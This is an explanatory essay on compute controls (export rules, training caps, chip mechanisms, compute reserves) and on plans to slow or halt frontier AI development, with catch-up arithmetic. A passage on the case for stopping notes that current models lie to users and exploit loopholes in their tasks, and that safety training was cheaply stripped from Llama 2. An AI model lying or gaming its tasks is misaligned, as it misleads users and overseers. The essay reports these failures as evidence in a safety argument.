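# Slowing or stopping dangerous AI development: what compute controls can do and what must be added to them

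## What compute controls are and why they are rarely proposed alone

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train or run AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Compute controls are rules that track, limit or set conditions on access to these chips, or that limit how much compute anyone may use. Governments already have some, mostly because of trade and military rivalry. Some researchers and campaigners want to use them for the harder task of slowing or stopping the development of AI systems that could do catastrophic harm, including superintelligence, which means AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks.

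Slowing, also called pacing, means lowering the rate at which more capable systems appear while development goes on. Stopping, or a halt, means allowing no development past a set level until stated conditions are met. A pause is a halt with a planned end or review.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for starting with chips. Its nineteen authors, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Cambridge and elsewhere, disagree about which controls, if any, would be desirable. They mostly discuss ordinary regulation, with a slowdown as one of many possible uses. They are sympathetic to the approach, so their list of its weaknesses deserves attention.

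### What goes into an AI system

AI progress has three technical inputs. Data is what a system learns from, algorithms are the methods and code that turn data into abilities, and compute is the processing power that runs the algorithms. People supply the expertise for all three.

The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations its chips perform. Between 2010 and 2023, the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million. The computation a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so better chips explain only part of that growth. The rest came from companies buying more chips. They kept buying because of scaling laws, which describe how a model's error on its training task falls smoothly and predictably as compute, data and model size increase. These laws are much less reliable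 for predicting when a particular skill will appear, so a limit on FLOP uses compute as a proxy for danger.

Like compute, algorithms can improve suddenly. The Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, came from researchers who had roughly the same data and compute as others before them.

Training produces or changes a model by using chips to process data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Inference runs the finished model to get answers or actions. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but millions of users ask for answers, and inference used more compute overall even before the recent boom. Google put inference at 60 per cent of its machine-learning energy use in 2019 to 2021, and Amazon's cloud business estimated it at 90 per cent of its workload.

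For a regulator, the difference in concentration matters more than the totals. Training a leading model took thousands of chips working together, while Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy took perhaps a few dozen. They conclude that rules on how people use AI are not enough on their own to address the worst risks, because nobody could find every copy of a dangerous model once it had spread. Someone has to act earlier, while the model is still in training.

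### Why chips are easier to govern than ideas

Compute has four properties that make it governable. It is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated.

Large AI computing facilities are detectable because of their size. In 2023, Amazon announced a supercomputer with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, storage and networking. A facility like that needs permits and a large grid connection, and it is visible from above. But satellite images don't reveal what the machines inside are computing, and most large data centres hold general-purpose hardware. A determined state could also build one underground, at considerable extra cost.

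Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it. A cloud company can cut off a customer by closing a network connection, and a chip working on one job cannot work on another at the same time. Ideas are harder to restrict. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Regulators can write numerical limits into chip export rules, and exporters can check whether a chip meets them before shipping it. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control office, moved to case-by-case review of licences to sell China the H200, an Nvidia chip, and similar products, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury reports that the policy covers chips that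 score below 21,000 on a standard measure called total processing performance and move less than 6,500 gigabytes a second to and from memory.

The size of a training run converts into hardware just as directly. Sastry and colleagues assume that an H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second at its peak, that a training run achieves 30 per cent of this, and that each chip-hour costs $5.60. On these assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 94 million chip-hours, which would take Amazon's 20,000 chips about 195 days and cost more than $500 million. Talent has no comparable unit, and citation counts are about the best measure available.

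The supply chain for advanced chips is concentrated in a few firms. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, manufactures the large majority of those chips, and Nvidia designed over 90 per cent of data-centre graphics processors when the paper was written. A rule that binds these few firms can therefore reach nearly everyone downstream of them. This concentration is the property most open to change, because it depends on the market and not on the physics of chips.

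### What governments can do with the lever

Sastry and colleagues sort the possible uses into visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility means knowing who is building what. A law that requires safety measures during training does little if the authorities don't know a training run took place. They could require cloud companies to identify large customers and report heavy use, or keep an international register of AI chips from factory to data centre. They might be able to tell training from inference without reading anyone's data, since a cluster that serves customers needs constant internet traffic, while a training cluster mostly reads from local storage. The best-known attempt at visibility was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

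Allocation means influencing who gets compute, and how much. Most existing examples, such as subsidised computing for universities, speed up AI development. But a government could also set a yearly quota on the production of AI chips, which would limit the compute available to everyone. A quota could raise prices, meet opposition from chipmakers, and reduce investment in factories, so that output might take years to recover after the quota ended.

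Their alternative is a compute reserve. A government, or several together, would buy most or all leading chips at market prices and release them at a chosen rate. If AI seemed to be moving too fast, the reserve might release half of the chips ordered in the past six months and hold the rest for at least six more. This would slow AI but not stop it. The authors acknowledge that a reserve would do little on its own, because total compute would keep growing, owners would keep their existing chips, and progress in data and algorithms would be affected only indirectly.

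Enforcement means preventing or punishing violations, and compute allows some unusual methods. Manufacturers could build chips that communicate quickly only within a small approved group, which would make them poorly suited to a giant cluster. A chip could carry a digital licence and slow down or switch off when the licence lapsed. A large run could też require cryptographic signatures from several parties before it started, an idea with a precedent in the locks on nuclear weapons. The authors call these mechanisms highly speculative. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) presented the same ideas to a wider audience, at a time when chips with the communication limit did not exist.

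The controls that recur in proposals for slowing or stopping AI act on quite different things:

| Kind of control | What it acts on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Sale of chips abroad and, more recently, their rental from abroad | US licences for advanced chips |
| Reporting thresholds | What the authorities know about large runs and clusters | Notice of any run above 10^26 FLOP |
| Caps on training runs | The total FLOP that a developer may put into a model | A ban on runs above a set size |
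| Inspection of data centres | The machines at a site and the work they do | Inspectors who check logs of past workloads |
| Mechanisms on the chip | What a chip will compute, and with which other chips | A licence that expires unless renewed |
| Limits on chip production | The number of new chips in the world | A yearly quota or a compute reserve |

The rules in force as of late 2026 fall mainly in the first two rows. Since 19 November, the United States has required a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre that gives companies headquartered in China and certain other countries more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates that threshold to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The EU's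 AI Act places extra requirements on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Neither the Act nor the American rule forbids a training run because of its size.

### The limits that its supporters concede

Compute controls work best when a dangerous ability takes a great deal of compute, compute is expensive, and using a lot of it requires a large data centre. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that all three conditions are becoming less true. Each year, better algorithms reach a given level of performance with fewer operations, better chips do more operations per dollar, and researchers are learning to split one training run across several smaller sites, which are harder to spot.

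The paper's partial answer is that the same improvements also help the leaders, so as long as extra compute keeps producing better models, each year's most capable models will come from a few very large developers whom a regulator can watch.

this only half reassuring. It helps a government that wants to keep an eye on the frontier. It does nothing for one that wants nobody to reach a fixed level of danger, because the compute needed for that level keeps falling and the number of actors who can afford it keeps rising.

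Some dangerous models may not need much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 required. It is not a weapon, but it shows that a model can surpass humans in a narrow field with relatively little compute. The 2023 executive order accordingly set a threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences that was a thousand times lower than its general one. Modifying a finished model can also make it more dangerous with little compute. With one graphics processor and $200, researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a model whose weights Meta had published.

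Evasion is another problem, and it gets worse the more a control hurts. Chinese buyers responded to American export controls by smuggling chips, buying chips that fell just outside the rules, and renting computing power. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the November rule is meant to stop rentals through data centres in third countries. In the longer term, a country that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to build its own supply chain. If it succeeds, it will end the concentration of supply that made the control possible.

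Compute controls could also do harm when they work. Reports on cloud customers could expose private or commercial information. Spies would want a regulator's file on every large training run, and a leak might teach rivals how to build the systems that the rule was meant to hold back. Critics such as Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard worry about the concentration of power. Sastry and colleagues take the worry seriously, because officials could abuse their control over compute and large companies could shape the rules to keep out competitors. They leave open whether anyone should have the power to set the pace of a whole technical field.

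Their main safeguard is to exempt ordinary computing. They estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so a narrow rule would spare almost everyone. But exempt computing also grows more capable each year. In response, they propose using governed compute to build defences, for instance in cybersecurity and against biological threats. Heim and colleagues call compute governance "one option among many".

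### The routes that stay open

A limit on compute leaves five ways for dangerous development to continue or resume, and each calls for a different remedy.

- Better methods. Algorithmic progress means better methods and data that let developers reach a given capability with less compute. Effective compute puts a number on it: the compute used, multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. A developer held to 10^25 FLOP whose methods become ten times as efficient has the effective compute of a 10^26 run. AI systems that do research could hasten this while running on chips that the rules permit. A compute limit does slow the search somewhat, since researchers need chips for experiments.

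- Copied models. Whoever copies a model's weights has the model and can skip the expensive part. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, transfers part of its ability cheaply and requires no theft of weights. The November 2026 rule also removed an American export control on the weights of the most advanced models, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes, though the government had already said it would not enforce the Biden-era regulation that contained it.

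- Actors outside the rules. A state that never joined an agreement can go on building, and so can a company that moves to such a state or a group with smuggled chips.

- Defection. A party to an agreement may cheat or walk out. The others need verification, the means to check that a party keeps to a rule without having to trust it. They also need to know the breakout time, which is how long a party that abandons the agreement would take to build the forbidden system.

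- Expiry. Restraint may end by plan or by political collapse, and the unused chips and methods that have piled up by then form an overhang, which permits a sudden jump. A compute reserve would build up part of that overhang by design, in government warehouses.

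## Choosing the aim: slowing development or stopping it

How much those five routes matter depends on the goal of the restraint. Some smuggled chips and better algorithms are tolerable if the goal is to halve the present pace of AI development, but not if it is to keep anyone from building superintelligence, because a single success anywhere would defeat that goal. In 2025 and 2026, two groups of researchers who largely agree about the danger published detailed plans, one for stopping and one for slowing. The groups disagree mainly about how long agreements last and whether safety research needs more capable systems to work on.

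### Telling the aims apart

The aims differ in what happens to the rate of progress while the restraint holds, and in what ends it.

| Aim | Rate of progress | What ends the restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing | Lower than it would have been, but above zero | Often no single event; the limits loosen by steps |
| Pausing | Zero past a set level | A date or a planned review |
| Stopping | Zero past a set level | A stated condition, such as strong evidence of safety |
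| Permanently preventing | Zero past a set level | Nothing |

Real proposals fit these categories less neatly. If one company stops development for six months, that is a pause for the company, because its progress drops to zero and the restraint ends on a set date. But worldwide development may not pause at all. If rivals are a month behind, they take the lead in the second month and the frontier keeps moving. The frontier stands still for the whole six months only if the company is more than six months ahead.

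A cap on training runs that rises each year slows development rather than stopping it, even though it always forbids some runs. Compute for notable systems doubled about every six months up to 2023, so a cap that doubled once a year would halve that pace. If the cap rises on a fixed schedule, developers can scale up whether or not anyone has made AI safer. If a regulator raises it only after developers pass certain tests, they must stop scaling at each step until they pass, and repeated failures turn the slowdown into a stop. If methods keep improving, even a cap that never rises slows development without stopping it.

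The third case is a ban that lasts until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement asking for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). This is a stop by the definition above, but it becomes permanent if the consensus never forms. It also matters a great deal who gets to declare that the consensus has formed.

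### The case for stopping

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long known for its pessimism about controlling superintelligence. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would forbid large training runs and restrict research towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using today's AI.

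Scher and colleagues begin their argument with the size of the risk. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. This is a good reason to act, but they need further premises to decide between slowing development and stopping it.

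One reason is that safety work is not on track. Alignment means getting an AI system's goals to match what people want. Engineers don't write those goals into a modern model line by line, and nobody can tell from its weights why it acts as it does. Users can still trick leading models into producing forbidden output, and models lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts. Scher and colleagues take these failures on easier problems as evidence about the harder problem of alignment. The hardest problems may appear only in systems too capable for anyone to correct afterwards.

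The paper acknowledges that it does not fully defend this premise. Present failures may not predict future ones, since a company may tolerate a chatbot that can be tricked when the damage is small, and try harder when the damage is greater. Still, developers have been trying to remove these faults.

The next premise is that nobody can predict where the danger begins. As the previous section explained, scaling laws forecast a model's error far better than its skills. AI systems that automate AI research could also advance the field from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months or a few years. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for such automation range from 2028 to 2033. Even developers who proceed slowly may discover the danger threshold only by crossing it. Scher and colleagues would therefore halt development before any system can automate AI research,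 and would cap training runs below the scale used for some models already released.

The case for stopping AI development, rather than slowing it, depends mostly on the premise that the danger will be invisible until it arrives. Slower progress would give safety research more time, but if the premise is true, nobody would know when that time had run out.

Scher and colleagues also hold that controls are easier to build before dangerous models exist. With each year of waiting, chips become more numerous and more widely spread, the bottlenecks in their supply ease, and the largest permitted training run can produce a more capable model. They believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but are less sure that it would be later. They admit that the political will for it does not exist.

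The argument also depends on safety researchers making real progress during the halt while studying models no more capable than today's. If they can't, the condition for ending the halt won't be met. The paper lists other drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, the loss of America's lead, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and some added risk of authoritarian rule.

### The case for a controlled slowdown

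The rival plan, "Plan A", appeared in July 2026 in *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, described a race to superintelligence that ended in disaster. *AI 2040*, whose six authors include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its timeline, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, and Plan A delays it to 2040.

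ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese trade press account, sets out the stages of a report's strategy. In 2029 the United States and China would suspend the development of new models but keep running existing ones, and by 2030 most countries would have joined them. The members would cap AI at the level of top human experts until 2039, spreading its use through the economy until 2035 and then bringing alignment research to maturity. From 2040 they would relax the cap, provided they had confirmed that the systems were safe. Companies would publish their research throughout so that everyone could see what the others were doing.

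Axios' *First look* (2026) presented Plan A as slowing something that people cannot prevent, while Semafor called it a temporary pause. Each account is partly right. The plan starts with a pause, continues with controlled progress, and ends with a long halt at a high ceiling, which lasts until there is a finding of safety. The plan is not slow by ordinary standards. According to ITmedia, in the scenario AI replaces about 85 per cent of human labour by 2035 and the economy grows by about 100 per cent a year.

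AI Futures Project compares Plan A with a full stop, which it calls Plan S. In discussing the scenario online, it called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A", but it has three main reasons for preferring Plan A.

The first is that agreements collapse. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, lasted about thirty years. *AI 2040* argues that even a well-run Plan S could plausibly fall apart within a decade or so, and that the race would then resume with little gained from the delay. It therefore favours advancing under supervision while the agreement still holds. But Plan A needs an agreement too. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the people who proposed Plan A put the chance of its deal collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 per cent. They also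 give the plan only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening at all.

A second reason is that a long halt gives a hidden laboratory with smuggled chips the years it needs to catch up. Continued frontier development under supervision also makes whatever such a laboratory can build less valuable. A secret system at the level of top experts could be a decisive military advantage in a world that stopped at today's level, but it would help its owner little if everyone openly used AI that capable.

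The third reason is that safety research needs capable systems, both to study and to help with the work. Techniques that work on weak models may fail on strong ones, and AI at the level of a human expert could do much of the research itself. This reason conflicts directly with MIRI's second premise, because the systems most useful for safety research are close to those that could automate AI research, and Scher and colleagues want to stop well short of that point.

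According to the paper, Plan S is better to the extent that the deal is stable and that more capable AI early in the deal helps little with safety or adds more risk than it removes. Plan A is better to the extent that the deal is unstable and that scaling up early is both helpful and safe. These conditions leave two combinations open. If the deal is stable and more capable AI is useful, there is time for either plan. If the deal is unstable and more capable AI is dangerous, neither plan does well, and I suspect many pessimists see the world in roughly this way.

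A collapse of the deal could also be worse under Plan A, because the plan involves building many new data centres. Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each power puts its new data centres where the other could seize or destroy them, so that neither is left with them if the deal fails. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives reasons to doubt that this would work in time. A delay of days could be fatal, and a defector might copy the model weights out just before the data centres were destroyed, or send troops to defend the buildings.

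A Lightcone staff member who worked on the scenario prefers a variant called "Plan A*", which relies much more on compute controls. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement, this commenter proposed letting algorithmic research continue while keeping the world's supply of chips tight, and guessed that in many cases this alone would gain 15 to 30 years. Whether that is roughly right depends on how fast algorithms improve when chips are scarce.

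The two aims are closer still in the versions of Plan S that AI Futures Project likes best, which accept that the deal will end. The parties stop making frontier AI more capable, spend several years deciding on a safe way forward, and then resume development. Compared with Plan A, the first pause is longer and holds AI at a lower level of capability.

### Who holds back, and who approves the next step

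Under both plans, all leading developers would hold back together. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, calls this collective restraint in a 2026 essay. He distinguishes it from individual restraint, which one actor can practise alone.

Individual restraint comes in two main forms. A developer can "burn a lead", which means using its head start for safety work without falling behind, or it can drop out of the race and accept that others will pass it. Neither requires anyone else's agreement or a new authority with power over other developers. But burning a lead can last only as long as the lead itself, and dropping out leaves everyone else's systems as dangerous as before.

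Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but enforced nothing elsewhere, they estimate that the next actor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Those periods are useful for a pause meant to finish a specific task, but they are far shorter than the decades MIRI has in mind.

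Collective restraint can last longer, and Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about it within one country. Governments already make the builders of nuclear plants and aircraft prove that their products are safe, and he thinks a company whose failure could kill everyone should have to prove at least as much to a neutral third party. Nobody has a government's power to enforce such a rule between countries, and Carlsmith is not sure anyone should. He worries mainly that international restraint would concentrate power over AI in a few hands, and that badly designed restraint would let authoritarian states gain an advantage.

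Carlsmith also distinguishes red-lighting, which forbids a dangerous step, from green-lighting, which approves the next step once it meets a safety standard. A system that only forbids is simpler because nobody has to judge whether a new model is safe enough, but he wants both. He expects a ban to be hard to sustain for several decades because there are many actors, political leadership changes, and it is difficult to verify that nobody is doing forbidden research. He would therefore use the time gained through restraint for alignment research with real AI systems, and would treat restraint as a series of decisions rather than one long pause after which the race resumes. He allows that pure red-lighting might still be worthwhile if further progress were dangerous enough.

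Red-lighting and green-lighting do not correspond exactly to stopping and slowing. A halt with a workable test at the end includes green-lighting, while a cap that rises on a fixed schedule does not, although it looks more permissive. Plan A depends on green-lighting at every stage, so it needs an institution that can refuse a company with a nearly finished model and a great deal of money at stake.

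Slowing and stopping are part of a wider set of strategies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an earlier MIRI report, describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. MIRI favours an "Off Switch", the legal and technical machinery for stopping dangerous AI work on demand, leading to a "Halt", a global moratorium until the field is justifiably confident that it can continue without catastrophe. The other three are an American national project to build advanced AI first, light regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage.

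Some restraint could occur in any of the four. A national project that got far enough ahead could use its lead to slow down, and sabotage would slow whoever suffered it, though Carlsmith thinks a system built on sabotage looks dangerously unstable. Plan A is closest to the Off Switch, since its members must be able to stop new training before they can safely permit any. The two camps need many of the same mechanisms but disagree about how to use them.

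### What delay costs

All of this assumes that gaining time is worthwhile. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) calculates what people now alive would lose by waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might prevent most deaths from disease and ageing. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, who might get a better surgeon by waiting but might die first.

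His simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Without it, people live another 40 years on average. If it goes well, medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, with probability x, everyone dies at once. Building it raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so x must be below about 97 per cent. This break-even risk depends heavily on the assumed gain. If a good outcome added only 20 years, it would be 33 per cent.

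In the more useful model, people can wait while safety work reduces the risk. The table below gives the best waiting times for some cases in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Each row assumes the remaining AI risk shrinks by a fixed percentage a year.

| Yearly fall in remaining risk | 5% risk at start | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
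| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Most of the best waiting times in Bostrom's result are short, but they run to decades when the risk is high and safety work is slow. The result is often summarised as a few years at most, which overstates it. If people also discount the future at 3 per cent a year, a 50 per cent risk that shrinks by 1 per cent a year justifies waiting 29 years, and if that risk does not shrink at all, the best choice is never to build.

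A simple rule explains the table. People who die during each year of waiting lose a future that they would have had only if the launch had gone well. Waiting another year is therefore worthwhile as long as it reduces the AI risk by more than roughly the yearly death rate multiplied by the chance of success. Bostrom's 40 years of remaining life correspond to a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year. If the AI risk starts at 20 per cent and shrinks by a tenth each year, it falls by about 2 percentage points in the first year. The loss from waiting that year is 2.5 per cent times 0.8, which is also 2 points. The two almost cancel, so the best wait is only eight months.

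Carlsmith uses a different death rate, 0.75 per cent a year, or about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people. He also assumes a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI, such as an engineered pandemic. He concludes that even if superintelligence eliminated both dangers, delay would be worthwhile as long as it cut AI risk by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks this is quite easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

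The best wait depends heavily on the rate chosen. In the example with a 20 per cent risk, Carlsmith's 0.75 per cent lengthens it from eight months to about ten years, and his 0.1 per cent to about 29. The ten-year figure is somewhat too high, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age. But Bostrom's constant 2.5 per cent overstates deaths in the first years of a delay about threefold, and those years matter most when choosing between a short delay and none.

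The larger disagreement is moral. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, and stresses that a complete judgement would have to consider more than his models do. Carlsmith calls it a glaring omission to ignore future people when the whole future is at stake. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Interests differ even among people now alive, since someone old or gravely ill has more reason to hurry than a healthy 20-year-old.

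Bostrom's later models bear more directly on the choice between slowing and stopping. They separate the time before anyone has artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, from a deliberate pause between having it and deploying it. He expects safety work to speed up sharply once researchers can test the actual system, and then to yield diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to move quickly towards AGI and then pause for months or a few years. When safety tests are available, the best policy is to launch early if they go well and wait if they don't, rather than to launch on a fixed date.

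Bostrom is closer to Plan A than to MIRI on this point, since he and Plan A both place the long wait after highly capable systems exist. Scher and colleagues would reply that by then it may be too late to stop. A pause after AGI is built works only if its owner can contain the system, keep others from stealing it and stay ahead of rivals throughout. Bostrom himself warns in his abstract that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

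### The case against both

Some people think that neither aim makes sense on present evidence. The most common objection to Plan A, as Zvi Mowshowitz relays it in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, is that superintelligence is not coming any time soon, so there is no reason to make large sacrifices to slow development that is already slow enough. Some of these critics point out that AI was supposed to have replaced radiologists by now and hasn't.

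Failed predictions are a fair reason to distrust confident dates, but a weaker reason to assume there is plenty of time, particularly if international controls take years to build. The AI Futures Project expects companies to build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years. If it takes close to ten, an emergency halt today would be premature.

Others accept that superintelligence could come soon and want to go ahead anyway. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a pseudonymous post by wolajacy (2026), attributes the present pace largely to a surge of investment that would be hard to restart. According to the post, a pause would frighten investors and probably turn into an AI winter, a long period of little funding or interest. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than running a moderate risk of extinction.

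The economic point affects both plans. A treaty may set a pause to end after two years, but progress won't resume on that date if the factories and investors have gone by then. MIRI would see this as a benefit, but it would be a serious problem for Plan A, which relies on a continuing boom to pay for its data centres and win public support.

The case for delay also depends on the size of the risk. In Bostrom's basic model, launching immediately is best at a 1 per cent risk unless safety work is extraordinarily fast. Carlsmith, who supports restraint, criticises advocates who would delay AI over a risk of 1 per cent or less without asking how quickly delay reduces it. For the same reason, he thinks demanding something like a formal proof of safety before lifting a halt could do more harm than good.

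He does firmly support "building the brakes", which means giving governments the ability to restrain AI if the evidence gets worse. MIRI makes a similar argument for its Off Switch, saying that people who see no need for a halt now should still want humanity to be able to carry one out. A sceptic would have to accept much less to support this than to support either plan. But governments would have to track chips and inspect data centres years before they knew whether they needed to, and those powers could be abused in the meantime.

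## Estimating how long a compute limit holds

By simple arithmetic, a strictly capped developer would catch up with today's best model in one to six years. A compute limit would therefore hold for much less time than the decades MIRI has in mind, or the 15 to 30 years that a commenter on Plan A hoped to gain from scarce chips. Researchers disagree mostly about whether the assumptions behind this arithmetic are right.

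### The basic arithmetic

Effective compute is E = C × A, where C is the FLOP in a training run and A is the efficiency of the methods. If A grows by a factor of g each year, it equals g^t after t years.

Suppose that the compute used in leading training runs grows 5x a year and efficiency grows 3x. Effective compute then grows 15x a year, and freezing training compute at today's level would still leave it growing 3x a year. The 5x is a round figure; *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses 4.5x for frontier models.

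Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that a combined measure of AI capability rises roughly with the logarithm of training compute. Each doubling of compute adds about the same amount of capability, so it makes more sense to compare growth rates in doublings. Growth of 15x a year is 3.9 doublings, and growth of 3x is 1.6. The freeze therefore leaves ln 3 / ln 15, or about 41 per cent, of the former pace, rather than the fifth that dividing 3 by 15 would suggest. If methods improve 6x a year instead of 3x, 53 per cent remains, and at 16x it is 63 per cent.

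A cap well below the frontier causes a longer delay, because it first sets developers back. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Suppose today's leading run takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times as much. The largest permitted run would match it once methods became 500 times as efficient, which takes ln 500 / ln g years. The last column of the table shows how many years would pass before a permitted run reached 100 times the effective compute of today's leading run, in case the danger begins there.

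| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Pace left if compute is frozen | Years for a capped run to match today's leader | Years to reach 100 times today's leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 41% | 5.7 | 9.8 |
| 6x | 53% | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| 16x | 63% | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 60x | 72% | 1.5 | 2.6 |

The delay is shorter than the times in the last column because developers would have taken some time to reach the higher level even without a limit. With growth of 15x a year and no limit, they would reach it in 1.7 years, so at g = 3 the limit delays them by about eight years.

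A lower cap holds longer, but not much longer if methods improve quickly. Each tenfold reduction adds 2.1 years at g = 3 and less than seven months at g = 60. To stop effective compute from growing, regulators would have to divide the cap by g every year. At g = 3, a cap that started at 10^24 FLOP would have to reach 10^22 in a little over four years. MIRI's draft leaves runs below that size unmonitored.

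These figures are calculated from simplifying assumptions and are not forecasts. The assumptions are that g stays constant, that it doesn't depend on how much compute researchers have, and that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Two others are that equal effective compute means equal danger and that nobody breaks the cap. The figures also leave out the compute used to run finished models.

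The period also starts before the treaty takes effect. At g = 3, two years of negotiation would leave only 3.7 of the 5.7 years, which is one reason Scher and colleagues don't want to wait.

### How researchers estimate g

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated g using the scores of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 at predicting text, mostly from Wikipedia. They started with a scaling law and treated each year of progress as if it multiplied both a model's number of weights and its amount of training text. After comparing about 90 versions of this statistical model, they concluded that the compute needed for a given performance had halved every 8.4 months.

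That makes g about 2.7. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to yearly gains of 6.3x to 1.8x. In the example with the 10^24 cap, a permitted run would match today's leader after 3.4 to 10.7 years.

Progress over the period was probably less smooth than a yearly rate suggests. The transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 (interval 3.3 to 45.7), which Ho and his co-authors equate to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Their estimate also leaves out improvements made after the main training, such as better fine-tuning or prompting a model to reason in steps.

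The 2025 paper, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, covered a wider range of abilities. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, on which frontier models gained about 0.55 units a year. To estimate how much of this gain came from compute, they looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation includes several sizes trained with the same recipe, so differences within a generation show the effect of extra compute alone.

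On average, raising the natural logarithm of compute by 1 raised capability by 0.168 units. Better methods added about 0.297 units a year at the frontier. Getting the same yearly gain from compute alone would require multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

This estimate is very uncertain. The second Llama generation alone gives 4x, the Llama 3.1 models give 20x, and the full range is 1x to 50x. The researchers distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

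A freeze on training compute would cut the yearly pace from 0.55 units to about 0.3, or about 55 per cent of the former pace. This is close to the 53 per cent in the table, but the agreement isn't independent evidence because both figures come from the same fit. The paper's range for the remaining pace is 0.1 to 0.5 units, or roughly 18 to 91 per cent of the former pace.

Their scale also converts roughly into time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. By this conversion, a gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by about 7.6 each year, and a gain of 0.3 units would still triple it.

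MIRI estimates much faster catch-up progress, at 16x to 60x a year. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a level that a frontier model has already reached. Followers have an advantage because they can copy published methods and distil stronger models. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their 2025 calculation, so it excludes some of this advantage.

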